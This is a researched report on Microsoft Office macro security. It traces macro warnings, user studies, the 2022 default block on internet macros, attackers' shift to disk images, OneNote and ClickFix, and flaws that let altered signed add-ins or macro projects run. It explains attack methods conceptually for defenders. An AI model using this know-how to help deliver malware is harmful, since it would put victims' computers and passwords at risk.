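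In December 2025, the hacking group APT28 (Fancy Bear) attacked targets in Ukraine and several EU countries with a malicious shortcut file. *A Shortcut to Coercion* (Dahan, 2026) reports that Windows already had code that could check a file's origin before running it, but the part of Windows that opened Control Panel components did not use it. The shortcut used that part to run a file from the attackers' server. Microsoft added the check there in February 2026, when it fixed the flaw as CVE-2026-21510.

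The new check stopped the attackers' code from running, but it happened too late to protect the user's password. When a user merely viewed a folder containing the shortcut, Windows contacted the attackers' server to look for an icon and sent it a scrambled form of the password. Attackers could try to recover the password from the scrambled form or use that form to log in elsewhere. Microsoft treated this as a separate flaw, CVE-2026-32202, and fixed it too.

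In October 2026 Microsoft fixed another flaw that attackers were already using, CVE-2026-96951. It let a specially made file open without the usual warning, Protected View or block (Zorz, 2026, *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)*). Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Zorz that it was the third flaw attackers had exploited that year in the Windows Shell, the part of Windows that displays folders and opens files. The second resulted from an incomplete fix for the first, and Narang said it was unclear whether the third had a similar cause.

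## Why macro malware spread despite warnings and signatures

Criminals who spread macro malware in the 2010s rarely needed a flaw in Windows or Office, because they could persuade people to run the macros themselves. By then, Office checked signatures, opened files from the internet in Protected View, and kept untrusted macros off until the user enabled them. Macro attacks still came back after some quiet years. Dark Reading's *Why Microsoft's New Office 2016 Macro Control Feature Matters* cites the security company McAfee's count of 45,000 new cases of macro malware in the third quarter of 2015, up from fewer than 10,000 a year earlier. That December, attackers cut off electricity in western Ukraine. Ehud Shamir of the security company SentinelOne analyzed a sample of their malware and found that it had arrived in Excel spreadsheets with macros. In June 2016, the US government issued an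 alert about the resurgence, CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware*.

### The Enable Content button

Microsoft's documentation described Office 2000's High setting as disabling unsigned macros without a message. However, Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, shows a notice in Office 2000 with buttons for OK and Help. Clicking OK opened the document and left its macros off. Dormann, writing for CERT/CC, compared the warnings in seven versions of Office:

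| Version | What the user saw | What the user could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Office 97 | A dialog with a clear warning that macros could do harm | Disable the macros, enable them, or not open the document |
| Office 2000, XP and 2003 | A less informative notice | Open the document without its macros |
| Office 2007 | A bar above the document, with an Options button that led to an explanation of the risk | Leave the macros off, which was the default, or select "Enable this content" and click OK |
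| Office 2010 and 2013 | A bar with one button, "Enable Content" | Click the button, or ignore it and leave the macros off |

The main change came in Office 2007. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* confirms that users could now enable unsigned macros through the bar, an option they did not have before. It also equates the new default with the old Medium setting. Word 2000 had defaulted to High, so Word users ended up with a looser default.

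Microsoft made the change in Office 2007 because it thought the older dialogs had failed. Most users dismissed a warning to get to the document, and they treated files from the internet the same as files from colleagues. Office 2007 opened every document immediately with untrusted macros off, so users had to decide only if they wanted the macros. This was an improvement for people who only wanted to read, because they stayed safe if they did nothing.

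Office 2010 then removed the step in which users saw the explanation. Dormann called this "a step backwards" because the bar gave no information about the consequences and offered only one obvious option. Users had to click the words "Macros have been disabled" to find an explanation, and Dormann noticed this only when the article was nearly finished. *How to Design Security Warning Messages to Protect Users* also objects to the word "content" on the button, since people without technical knowledge may not realise that it means code.

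Office 2010 also introduced Protected View and Trusted Documents, as Microsoft's *Security overview for Office 2010* explains. To leave Protected View, the user clicked "Enable Editing" on its yellow bar. If the file contained macros, a second bar showed an "Enable Content" button. Clicking it made the file a Trusted Document, and from then on Office ran its macros without a prompt.

### How an Emotet attack worked

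Criminals began spreading Emotet, a malware family, through macros in 2014. Their emails carried an Office document or a link to one, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022). Netskope's *Office Documents and Cloud Apps* (2022) describes a January 2022 attack that used an Excel workbook. Attackers commonly disguise such emails as invoices, orders or shipping notices.

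When the victim opened the workbook, it displayed a message from the attackers claiming that the file would open only on a computer and only after the victim clicked "Enable Content". The attackers actually needed both steps to run the macro. They told victims not to use a web-based viewer because it would have shown the file without running the macro. Once the victim clicked, the macro installed Emotet.

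Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) explains that criminals had lost interest in macros in the 2000s partly because VBA was poorly suited to recording keystrokes or intercepting web traffic. They came back when they realised that a very simple macro could download another program to do those things. By then most people had learned not to run programs that arrived by email. Macros needed only a click from the victim, whereas attacks on flaws in Office failed once the victim had installed the fix, and flaws that nobody had fixed yet were expensive to buy.

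Attackers used various messages to persuade people to enable macros. Symantec collected examples, including one that began "This document is protected", which presented the warning as a sign of security. In a PowerPoint attack from early 2022, victims who refused the macros saw only a blank page, and Netskope suggests this may have prompted some to try again and enable them. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) found that 313 of the 615 malicious documents received by one organisation concerned financial matters. Others contained only a picture with instructions to enable content.

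### How common macro attacks were

The best-known figure comes from Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* (March 2016), which reported that 98% of Office-targeted threats used macros. The figure covers only attacks on Office, and Microsoft noted that it counted detections, which were not necessarily successful infections. Still, it shows how strongly attackers preferred macros to software flaws. The 2019 analysis found a similar pattern in company data, with 1,370 malicious documents but only 158 samples that used a publicly known flaw.

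Office files made up about 20% of the malicious downloads that Netskope blocked for its customers before a large Emotet campaign in spring 2020, and nearly 50% during it. The share was 43% in the second quarter of 2021, according to Techzine's *Office Documents responsible for 43% of all malware downloads*, and 31% in January 2022, according to Netskope's *Microsoft Office* (2022). These figures somewhat overstate the role of macros, because some malicious Office files try to send the reader to a harmful website instead of using macros.

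Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, came closer to measuring how intruders got in. Its *Quarterly Threat Report* (2022) describes "pre-ransomware" incidents, in which Expel found malware linked to ransomware groups and removed it before anyone could demand a ransom. In the first three months of 2022, 55% of these incidents began with a macro in an Office document, and none began with a software flaw. Expel's higher figure of 82% also includes attacks using zipped JavaScript files.

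The 55% figure covers only pre-ransomware incidents, which made up 5% of all Expel's incidents, while 57% were attempts to break into business email accounts, mostly with stolen passwords. There may have been as few as 11 pre-ransomware incidents, because Expel's percentages for them include 9%, 18%, 27%, 55% and 82%, which are all elevenths rounded to the nearest percent. Macros were probably a leading way in for ransomware groups, but far from the most common threat to companies overall.

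### Experiments with warnings

*Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (Gutfleisch, Peiffer and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond to the two yellow bars. The researchers told 36 people in Germany that the study measured the speed of a new Outlook add-on. Each participant played an executive assistant and worked through 14 emails. Four emails from the boss and four phishing emails had attachments with macros, and no task required enabling them. Even so, 23 people enabled at least one macro, and 17 enabled at least one from a phishing email.

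Many participants did not understand what they were agreeing to. In interviews, 26 said they saw no risk in the warning or did not know what it was about. Eleven said they clicked instinctively or out of habit. Thirteen believed they had to click both buttons to see the whole document. Nobody clicked the warning itself for more information. The researchers found no significant link between enabling macros and either computer skills or knowledge of macros, though with 36 people they could easily have missed a moderate one.

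The warning also seems to have come too late. With the phishing emails, participants enabled macros 39 times and only once ignored the warning and left macros off. Most people who avoided the attack seem to have recognised the email as phishing before they reached the warning. One participant said he considered the risk ruled out because he had already judged the email.

The researchers recruited a small sample of young, well-educated people through their own acquaintances. Participants worked on someone else's computer, which may have made them less careful, although they had been told about a recent security breach at the imaginary company. No comparison group saw a different warning, so the study can't show how many mistakes a better warning would have prevented.

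*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) used comparison groups to study 14,773 employees of one company over 15 months. The company sent them simulated phishing emails, some with attachments that tried to get them to enable macros. Warnings above suspicious emails reduced the number of employees who fell for them, and detailed warnings worked no better than short ones. Voluntary training offered after a mistake made employees more likely to fall for later emails. A significant share of employees eventually made a mistake.

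Warnings can therefore work, at least in an email program. However, Lain and colleagues put warnings only on simulated phishing emails, whereas Office showed its warning bar on every document with an untrusted macro, including harmless ones.

### False alarms from unsigned macros

A missing signature would have been a useful sign of danger if most legitimate macros had been signed, but signing apparently never became universal. Gutfleisch and colleagues observe that when Office 2000 disabled unsigned macros, most users could not run the macros in their documents.

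Suppose Priya, a careful employee in accounts, opens 200 different harmless workbooks with unsigned macros in a year, and one malicious workbook. Office shows the same warning bar on all 201. If she spends five minutes checking each file with its sender, she spends almost 17 hours a year to catch one attack. If she always clicks Enable Content, her macros work 200 times and she may not notice the one time she installs malware, so she learns that clicking is the right choice.

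Now suppose her company has 500 employees in the same position and trains them so well that each refuses to enable the malicious workbook's macros 95% of the time. On average, 25 people will still enable them, and the attacker may need only one.

This explanation fits people who use macros often. One participant in the German study said activating macros was fairly common in everyday life. The explanation is weaker for the 22 participants who said they did not know what macros were or how people used them. They may have picked up the habit from other prompts. Gutfleisch and colleagues blame a "click habit" that people had learned from two decades of using software, and they think the Enable Editing bar made it worse by appearing just before the macro warning. One participant complained that the two bars were the same yellow and impossible to tell apart.

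### The attacker's text beside the button

Office showed its macro warning in a narrow bar above a document the attacker had written. The attacker could use the document to explain the warning away, and had far more space for this than Office had given the warning.

Attackers thought these messages were worth some effort. From 2015, Check Point Research used software to read the pictures in documents and look for requests to enable macros. It found hundreds of thousands of malicious documents, most of which would download Emotet. The attackers responded by distorting the pictures slightly, so that people could still read them but the software could not.

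People also enabled macros without these messages. In the German study, only two of the phishing emails came with instructions for enabling macros. Participants enabled macros 93 times, 54 of them in workbooks from the boss, where nobody had asked them to. Office's own design was confusing enough to produce many of the clicks, and attackers who added a false explanation built on a misunderstanding that many readers already had.

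### Trusted Documents

Trusted Documents, which remembered a user's choice to enable macros in a file, probably contributed least to the spread of macro malware. Emotet didn't need this, because its macro had to run only once to install a program that stayed on the computer after the victim closed the document. The feature also reduced the number of warnings, so someone who opened the same budget every week had to answer only once. And the trust covered a single file, whereas Office 2000's trusted list covered everything from a signer.

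Its main fault was that mistakes were hard to undo. Office Watch's *More hidden document traces* reports that Office kept its record of these files in the Windows registry, with no direct way to remove a single entry. To undo a mistaken click, a user had to find a setting several menus deep and clear the whole list.

### The optional block of 2016

In March 2016, along with the 98% figure, Microsoft announced a Group Policy setting for Office 2016 that removed the button for documents from the internet. If an administrator turned the setting on, Word, Excel and PowerPoint used the file's security zone to identify these documents and block their macros. In Microsoft's example, an imaginary employee called James follows a criminal's instructions and leaves Protected View. He then sees a notice that his administrator has blocked the macros, and he can't enable them from the document. In October,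 Microsoft extended the setting to Office 2013, as it announced in *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection* (2016).

The setting did not depend on James recognising the attack, which made it a much better defence than a warning. However, Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* notes that the setting was still off by default in early 2022. It is unclear how many organisations had turned it on, but the attacks Expel was still finding after six years suggest that many had not. Some of the documents may instead have reached their victims without a Mark of the Web, and the setting would not have stopped those.

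From 2016, Microsoft had a setting that removed the button for enabling macros in files from the internet, but some users had no administrator to turn it on for them. Check Point Research imagines Jessica, a 17-year-old with free antivirus software and no security policy, and concludes that only Microsoft could fix the problem for people like her. This is the most important of the four explanations, because habit, false alarms and misleading messages could lead to an infection only where Office still offered the button.

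### Customers who relied on macros

Microsoft had a serious reason to leave the button in place. In its 2007 overview, it described a choice between protection and productivity, and argued that a company loses work when it disables macros. Stricter defaults can also backfire. *How to Design Security Warning Messages to Protect Users* points out that Excel 2003's notice offered no convenient way to enable macros, so people would probably have enabled them for every file to avoid seeing it again, which is less safe than enabling them in one document.

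Not everyone needed the button, however. Dormann imagines an organisation of 10,000 people in which only ten, all in finance, use macros. Dormann advises disabling macros without notification for everyone else, and letting the finance staff run only signed macros, and only in Excel. An administrator who knows the organisation can do this, but Microsoft had to choose one default for millions of customers without knowing which of them needed macros.

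But Microsoft could have set different defaults for internal files and files from the internet. In its 2007 overview, it had already called it acceptable for users to dismiss warnings on low-risk internal documents, but not on documents from the internet. Windows had been marking internet files since 2004. Customers' reliance on macros was a good reason to keep the button for enabling them on a colleague's spreadsheet, but a much weaker reason to offer it on a stranger's attachment. Until 2022, Office offered it on both by default, with one extra click to leave Protected View for the attachment.

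## The 2022 default block on macros from the internet

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and stop offering an Enable Content button for them. Administrators had been able to impose a similar block since 2016, but the new one would be on by default. Kellie Eickmeyer, the Microsoft product manager who announced the change, said that Office warned people about macros, but they "could still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button", as quoted by Thurrott.

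The new default mattered most to small businesses and home users, who had found the earlier setting hard to turn on, according to Sophos' *Office macro security*. Microsoft says the policies that control macros still work only in the enterprise edition of its Microsoft 365 apps, not in the edition for smaller businesses.

### Release, withdrawal and return

Microsoft distributes Office updates through several channels. Preview channels get new features first, and organisations that want time to test can choose slower ones. The block took almost a year to reach every channel for the five main programs, and longer for two other programs.

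| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Microsoft announces the block for Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word |
| 12 April 2022 | Release begins in the preview of the Current Channel |
| Early July 2022 | Microsoft withdraws the block from the Current Channel |
| 27 July 2022 | Release begins again in the Current Channel |
| 11 October 2022 | The block reaches the Monthly Enterprise Channel |
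| 10 January 2023 | The block reaches the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel |
| 14 February 2023 | Microsoft adds Publisher |
| 13 August 2024 | Microsoft adds Project |

Microsoft gave no warning of the July withdrawal. Office Watch notes that a user, Vince Hardwick, posted a question under the original announcement on 6 July, a day before Microsoft told administrators. In its notice, reproduced in AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft, don’t give up on this please*, Microsoft said only that it was acting on feedback. Eickmeyer then said that the withdrawal was temporary and would give Microsoft time to "enhance usability", according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022).

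Windows Report's *Microsoft will begin blocking Office macros by default* says some users complained that they could not find the Unblock option, and others that unblocking several documents every day was tiresome. Better instructions would help the first group, but the second needs another way of trusting files, such as signing the macros or keeping the files in a Trusted Location.

Microsoft mostly responded with better instructions, and the block itself seems to have changed little. Microsoft announced the block's return on 20 July, less than two weeks after the notice. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* found about a thousand new words in the documentation, mostly in a table of ways to get macros running again.

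### The missing button

When Bob opens his supplier's workbook, prices.xlsm, from an email, Excel now displays a banner headed "Security Risk", with a message that Microsoft has blocked the macros because the file's source is untrusted. The only button, Learn More, opens an article about the dangers of macros and how to enable them if necessary.

Bob can still run the macro if he ticks Unblock in the file's Properties and opens the workbook again. An attacker could tell him how to do this, just as earlier attackers told people to click Enable Content. But Bob would have to follow several steps outside the document, so he could no longer enable the macro by reflex.

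Microsoft also left users' earlier trust decisions in place, so if Bob had clicked Enable Content on a workbook before the change, its macros would keep running afterwards. This avoided breaking files that people already used, but any macros they had enabled by mistake would keep running too.

### How Office decides whether to run a macro

When a file with a Mark of the Web contains macros, Office goes through a list of rules and applies the first one that fits. In the subscription versions, the order is:

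1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, run the macros.
2. If a trusted publisher signed the macros, run them.
3. If an administrator has set a policy that blocks or allows the macros, follow it.
4. If the user clicked Enable Content on this file before the default changed, run the macros.
5. Otherwise, block the macros and show the Security Risk banner.

Microsoft's 2022 change affected only the last rule. Before then, Office applied the user's own macro settings at that step and, by default, offered the Enable Content button. Versions that customers buy outright, such as Office 2019 and Office LTSC 2021, apply rule 4 before rule 3, so a user's old decision to trust a document overrides an administrator's policy.

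Suppose Bob's company has set no macro policy. He receives prices.xlsm, a workbook containing a macro, by email and saves it in his Downloads folder. Outlook marks the file as coming from the internet. The folder isn't a Trusted Location, the macro is unsigned, and Bob has never opened the workbook before, so Office reaches rule 5 and blocks the macro.

If the supplier had signed the macro and Bob's company had already made the supplier a trusted publisher, Outlook would mark the workbook the same way, but Office would stop at rule 2 and run the macro. This would happen even if an administrator had turned on the policy against macros from the internet, because Office checks policies only at rule 3.

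Finally, suppose a colleague puts the original, unsigned workbook in a shared OneDrive folder, and the OneDrive sync program copies it to Bob's computer. The sync program adds no mark, so the five rules for internet files don't apply. Office uses its ordinary macro settings, which by default disable the macro but show the Enable Content button. Bob can click that button to run the same macro that Office blocked when it came by email.

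The signed workbook shows that a trusted signature overrides internet origin. This order makes sense because the mark records only that a file came from outside, and companies need many such files. A trusted signature is more specific evidence, because someone has already decided to accept macros from that signer. Without this rule, Bob would have to unblock every new version of the supplier's workbook, and would soon do so out of habit.

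But the order also makes Office ignore the mark in some cases where it would be useful. A criminal could take a genuine copy of the supplier's workbook, change a cell that the signed macro relies on and send the file to Bob. The signature doesn't cover cells, so it would still be valid. Outlook would mark the file as coming from the internet, but Office would run the macro anyway.

### Exceptions to the order

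Excel add-ins, which are files that add functions to Excel, follow a stricter rule. If an add-in has a Mark of the Web, a trusted publisher's signature isn't enough to let it run. Someone must remove the mark or save the add-in to a Trusted Location. Microsoft introduced this restriction in 2016 as part of a security fix. For PowerPoint add-ins, a trusted publisher's signature is enough.

Office 2000 let users accept a new signer while opening that signer's document. Users can no longer do this with a file from the internet. To add the signer as a trusted publisher themselves, they must first remove the Mark of the Web from the file, according to Microsoft's instructions.

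Office also blocks macros in files on a network share that Windows places in the internet zone. A user may still see the Unblock box, but ticking it doesn't override the block.

The default block applies only to Office on Windows. Microsoft did not change Office for Mac, Android or iOS, or the version that runs in a web browser.

### The decline in macro attacks

The security company Proofpoint's July 2022 report, *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, has the best-known figures. It reports that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, such as archives and disk images, rose by nearly 175%.

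Proofpoint based these figures on campaigns that its researchers analysed by hand. A campaign of a million emails counts the same as one of a hundred, so the figures describe attackers' choice of method better than the number of people at risk. They also don't show how many attacks succeeded.

Some of the percentages started from small numbers. Campaigns using shortcut files increased by 1,675%, to almost 18 times the original count, which would fit a rise from 4 campaigns to 71. But attackers did change their behaviour, and at least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracked took up shortcut files after February 2022. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* notes that state-backed groups from Russia and North Korea used shortcut files as well as ordinary criminals.

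In May 2023, Proofpoint published a longer study covering January 2021 to March 2023. It found almost 700 campaigns using VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many using Excel 4.0 macros, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* says the combined number fell by two-thirds in 2022. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* reports that macros "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data for early 2023.

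IBM's security research team, X-Force, counted emails and found an even steeper decline. It reported that spam carrying documents with VBA macros fell by 93% in 2023 compared with the previous year, and that almost none appeared after late March. Two companies with different data and methods thus both found that macros had become rare in email attacks by spring 2023.

### How much the block contributed

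Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way*, a summary of the 2023 study, says Microsoft's blocks were the main cause of the change. The 66% figure from July 2022 is weak evidence for this because Proofpoint stopped counting in June, before the main release on 27 July. Until then, only people on the preview channel and some on the Current Channel had received the block, so most potential victims still had the Enable Content button.

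If Microsoft caused this early decline, it did so mainly by announcing the block, because macros still worked on most computers that spring. Proofpoint believes that attackers changed their methods in response to the announcements, and some of the timing supports this. Of the 15 groups it saw using .iso disk images during the period, more than half started after January 2022. However, campaigns with VBA macros rose slightly in March and April, after the announcement, and didn't fall until May and June.

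The figure also spans an earlier change to Excel 4.0 macros. In October 2021, the month Proofpoint's count begins, Microsoft announced that it would disable these older macros by default. Malwarebytes reports that Microsoft did so in January 2022. Some of the combined decline may therefore be unrelated to the block on VBA macros.

Campaigns using VBA macros also fell by about 70%, so the Excel 4.0 change can't explain the whole decline. According to Computer Weekly, Proofpoint counted just under 70 such campaigns in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022.

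A single criminal group can also change the totals. Excel 4.0 macros surged in March 2022, probably because the group behind Emotet was sending more campaigns than usual. Its activity fell in April, and it began trying other kinds of attachment. Comparing October with March would have shown a smaller decline than the comparison with June.

This problem is worse for IBM's figure because IBM counted emails. Proofpoint (2023) found that Emotet's operators sent over 25 million messages in 2022, more than twice as many as the next most active group, and that they were slow to adapt to the loss of macros. IBM saw almost no macro spam after campaigns by Emotet and one other group in March 2023. Much of the 93% decline could therefore reflect decisions by very few criminals.

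The methods attackers adopted are better evidence that the block mattered. Disk images were useful mainly because files inside them did not receive the Mark of the Web, so a macro document delivered this way would still show the Enable Content button. Attackers could also use disk images to deliver programs without any macro. Disk images had offered these advantages for years, so the block helps explain why so many groups started using them in the first half of 2022.

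CyberScoop reports that leading criminal groups used disk images (.iso files) much less after Microsoft partly fixed the problem with the mark in November 2022. Email filters may also have contributed to the decline. IBM suggests that they had started treating disk images as suspicious because few people have a legitimate reason to email one.

Macros also stayed rare after the block had reached the slower channels. A temporary lull in Emotet's activity would not explain why other groups didn't return to macros. The block was probably the main reason for the lasting decline, but neither 66% nor 93% measures its effect. To measure it, researchers would need to compare similar users with and without the block over the same period.

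### From disk images to OneNote

Attackers tried several replacements for macros at once. One was HTML smuggling, in which an attached web page contains a scrambled malicious file that the victim's browser reassembles. Proofpoint saw its use increase between June and October 2022 and again in February 2023. But IBM measured a 96% drop over 2023 as a whole, probably because security software got better at detecting it.

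Attackers also turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. A OneNote file can contain other files, including scripts, so attackers could hide malicious code in a harmless-looking page of notes. *Hackers Are Pivoting to OneNote Documents for Malware Delivery* (Comeau, 2023) reports that Proofpoint saw six such campaigns in December 2022. Proofpoint saw more than 50 in January, according to TechRadar's *Malicious use of Microsoft OneNote documents on the rise*. Within a few months there had been more than 120, according to The Register.

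In April 2023 Microsoft took steps to block embedded files with dangerous extensions in OneNote. IBM credits this with ending the campaigns, although it recorded very little activity after March. As with macros, some attackers may have switched to other methods before the block. Microsoft also blocked XLL add-ins from the internet in Excel, which were another replacement for macros.

Some attackers went back to exploiting old flaws in Office. The flaw that IBM saw most often in malicious documents in 2023 was CVE-2017-11882, in Office's equation editor. Microsoft had fixed it in November 2017, so these attacks only worked on computers that still lacked that fix more than five years later. The block didn't stop these attacks because they didn't use macros.

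Attackers had to spend time on these changes. TA570, a group known for spreading the Qbot malware, had used macros almost exclusively. After the block, it tried as many as six methods in one month. Selena Larson and Joe Wise of Proofpoint predicted in 2023 that no single method would last as long as macros had. The constant changes also made attacks harder for defenders to anticipate, and defenders had to develop new protections more quickly.

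By the end of 2023, IBM saw attackers relying more on links, either in the email itself or in an attached PDF. Links and PDFs are common in ordinary business email, so a company can't simply block them as it might block disk images. In 2025 Proofpoint's *Human Factor Report* found that malicious emails used links four times as often as attachments.

### Persuading people to run commands

The most successful recent replacement for macros is a trick called ClickFix. A web page displays a fake error message and tells the visitor to fix it by copying a command, pasting it into a window that accepts commands, and running it. The command installs malware.

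The security company ESET (2025) reported that ClickFix had grown by more than 500% and made up nearly 8% of all attacks the company blocked, second only to phishing. Proofpoint found an increase of nearly 400% between May 2024 and May 2025, according to SC Media's *ClickFix phishing links increased nearly 400% in 12 months, report says*. ESET (2026) recorded a further 108% rise between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

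Microsoft's 2025 report on digital threats, as described by SC Media, found that attackers first got in through ClickFix in 47% of attacks and through phishing in 35%. The ClickFix figure isn't comparable with ESET's 8%, which covers everything its software blocked, including attacks that never reached anyone. Microsoft also reports that its incident response team traced only 28% of the breaches it investigated to phishing or social engineering of any kind, so the trend is clearer than ClickFix's exact share.

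ClickFix avoids the macro block completely. The attacker doesn't need an Office document, and the victim runs the command, so Office can't check a file's signature or origin. Copying and pasting a command takes more effort than clicking Enable Content, and perhaps as much as finding the Unblock box. If people will do this to follow instructions on a web page, extra steps alone may not explain why the block worked against macro attacks.

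Removing the button probably had more effect on people who clicked out of habit. People don't paste commands into a computer by reflex, so ClickFix has to persuade them. Attackers may also prefer it because email filters can inspect an attached workbook more easily than a web page that the victim visits later. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

### Macros in 2025 and 2026

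Recent reports rarely count macros separately, but some include figures that can be used to estimate an upper limit. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that in each month from April to June 2026, 94% to 96% of attacks that used a malicious attachment or similar payload tried to steal passwords, and 4% to 6% delivered malware. Since criminals mainly use macros to install malware, macros were probably involved in no more than about 6% of these attacks, and perhaps far fewer.

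Word documents made up 9% of the malicious files, but some of them may not have contained macros. Attackers often use a Word document to display a QR code that leads to a fake login page. In June 2026, Word documents carried 40% of the QR code attacks that Microsoft detected. These attacks work even if Office blocks every macro, because the victim only has to scan the code.

The 6% limit can't be compared directly with the older figures. Expel's 55% from early 2022 covered how ransomware groups got into its customers' systems, whereas Microsoft counted malicious emails, most of which were unrelated to ransomware. Macros could be rare in email overall and still matter more in the most serious attacks.

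Hornetsecurity analysed more than 70 billion emails for its 2026 report and found that malware had increased by more than 130% in a year, while phishing rose by just over 20%, according to Help Net Security's *Email blind spots are back to bite security teams*. Microsoft, by contrast, describes a long-term decline in malware's share of malicious email. The two companies protect different customers and may classify attacks differently, so Microsoft's 6% may not be an upper limit for everyone.

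Macros also remain useful to spies, who may need only one official whose computer runs them, whereas criminals who send millions of emails need a method that works on most computers. Recorded Future's *Russia-Aligned TAG-110 Targets Tajikistan with Macro-Enabled Word Templates* (2025) describes a group that was still using macros against public bodies in Tajikistan.

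## Attacks that passed through valid signatures

Since 2022, Office has blocked most macros from the internet, but it still runs them if a trusted publisher signed them. The security-testing company Outflank has studied how an outsider could exploit this exception. Its *So you think you can block Macros?* points out that a trusted signature also exempts a macro from AMSI, the Windows feature that lets antivirus software inspect a macro as it runs. An attacker who can misuse trusted signed code therefore faces fewer obstacles than one who sends an unsigned macro.

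### Microsoft's signed Excel add-ins

The Analysis ToolPak, an add-in that comes with Excel, adds statistical functions. It includes VBA code signed by Microsoft and a compiled library that does the calculations. When the add-in opens, the signed code reads a file name and a folder from cells in a hidden worksheet and uses them to find and load the library.

As with any signed macro, Microsoft's signature covered the code but not the cells. Outflank's *A phishing document signed by Microsoft* describes how an attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2021-28449, by taking a genuine copy of the add-in, changing the cells to point to a malicious library, and sending the file to a victim. The signature stayed valid because the code was unchanged. Microsoft's code then loaded the malicious library, and Excel gave no warning, even if the library was unsigned or on a remote server.

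Office treated the signature as evidence that the code was safe, whatever it did. Outflank had seen clients add Microsoft's certificate to their trusted publisher lists, so the altered add-in would have run on those clients' computers without a prompt. Other users would have seen a macro warning, but anyone who inspected the signature would have found a genuine Microsoft one. The flaw affected Excel 2013, 2016 and 2019, and Outflank found vulnerable signed copies dating from 2009.

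An attacker could also fill the cells with text that passed as a file path but contained commands. The signed code checked the text as a path, then put it into a command and ran it as an Excel 4.0 macro. Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion between information and instructions. Excel's Solver add-in had a related flaw, because it looked for its library in its own folder, where an attacker could have put a different one.

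Outflank reported the problem in November 2020, and Microsoft fixed it in April 2021. Correcting the add-ins was not enough, because the old copies still had valid signatures, so an attacker could send one.

Waiting for Microsoft's certificates to expire would not have helped either, because Microsoft had timestamped the signatures. SignPath, a code-signing company, explains in *On the Importance of Trust Validation* that software may also keep accepting a signature from a revoked certificate if the timestamp is earlier than the revocation. Outflank believed that nobody could revoke timestamped Office documents.

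Revocation would also have affected much more than the faulty add-ins. Microsoft appeared to use a new certificate every six months, so it would have had to revoke many certificates to cover files going back to 2009. Each had presumably also signed harmless software.

Microsoft changed Excel instead. By default, signed code can no longer load an unsigned library, and the corrected add-ins treat text from cells more carefully. The second part of Outflank's *A phishing document signed by Microsoft* compares how Excel handled old and new files and infers that Excel now accepts Microsoft's own add-ins only if Microsoft signed them after the update. If so, the timestamps that had kept the old files valid also let Excel reject them.

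Microsoft's *Add-ins and VBA macros disabled* confirms that Office now disables some older add-ins, "even ones originally obtained from Microsoft". If updating an add-in doesn't help, a user can re-enable it by editing the registry and putting the file in a Trusted Location.

Unlike Microsoft, other publishers can't change Excel to reject their old macros. Outflank advises a company that has signed a vulnerable file to be ready to replace its signing certificate. Once customers remove the old certificate from their trusted lists, the faulty macro loses its privileges, but so does every sound macro that the company has not yet re-signed. Reviewing the code before signing it takes much less work. Outflank warns in particular against signing all of an organisation's old internal macros without analysing them, since this lets flawed code bypass defences that would otherwise apply.

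### Macro projects altered after signing

The ToolPak attack left the macro project alone. With CVE-2020-0760, someone could alter the project itself without invalidating the signature.

Besides code, a macro project can contain references to type libraries, which are files that describe functions in other programs that the macro can use. A macro that sends reports by email, for example, might refer to Outlook's library. Microsoft's *Description of the security update for Office 2016* (April 2020) says the flaw arose because Office "incorrectly loads arbitrary type libraries".

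The published specification for VBA files, Microsoft's *[MS-OVBA]*, suggests how this affected signatures. To calculate the original hash, Office combines the project's name, its source code and a few other details. For each type library, it adds only the same single byte. The hash therefore reflects how many libraries the project uses but not which ones. If someone changed Alice's macro to refer to a malicious library instead of Outlook's, the hash would stay the same and her signature would still be valid. Microsoft does not say that this gap is CVE-2020-0760, but it fits Microsoft's descriptions of the flaw.

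Microsoft fixed the problem in two stages. In April 2020, it restricted the libraries that macros could use. Microsoft said Office might block libraries stored on internet or intranet servers or downloaded from the internet. Macros that needed a blocked library stopped with the message "Can't find project or library". Administrators could allow intranet libraries again, but Microsoft advised them to keep internet libraries blocked.

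In the second stage, Microsoft added a new signature format called V3 to Office in updates between December 2020 and March 2021. The V3 hash includes the full reference to each library, along with details such as the project's language, version and help file. If someone swaps a library in a V3-signed macro, the hash changes and the check fails.

However, Office still accepts signatures in the older formats by default, because rejecting them would have disabled every macro that companies had already signed. Microsoft recommends that administrators list their signed files, sign them again in the V3 format, and check that everything still works. They can then turn on the policy "Only trust VBA macros that use V3 signatures", which makes Office ignore the older formats.

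Signing the files again gives little protection until the administrator turns on that policy. Suppose a company has 300 signed macros and has put V3 signatures on 299 of them. While the policy is off, an attacker who has kept an old copy of any of the 300 can alter it, and Office will still accept its old signature. Turning the policy on prevents this, but it also stops the macro without a V3 signature from working. An administrator who isn't sure they have found every macro therefore has a strong reason to wait, and the company remains exposed until the policy is on.

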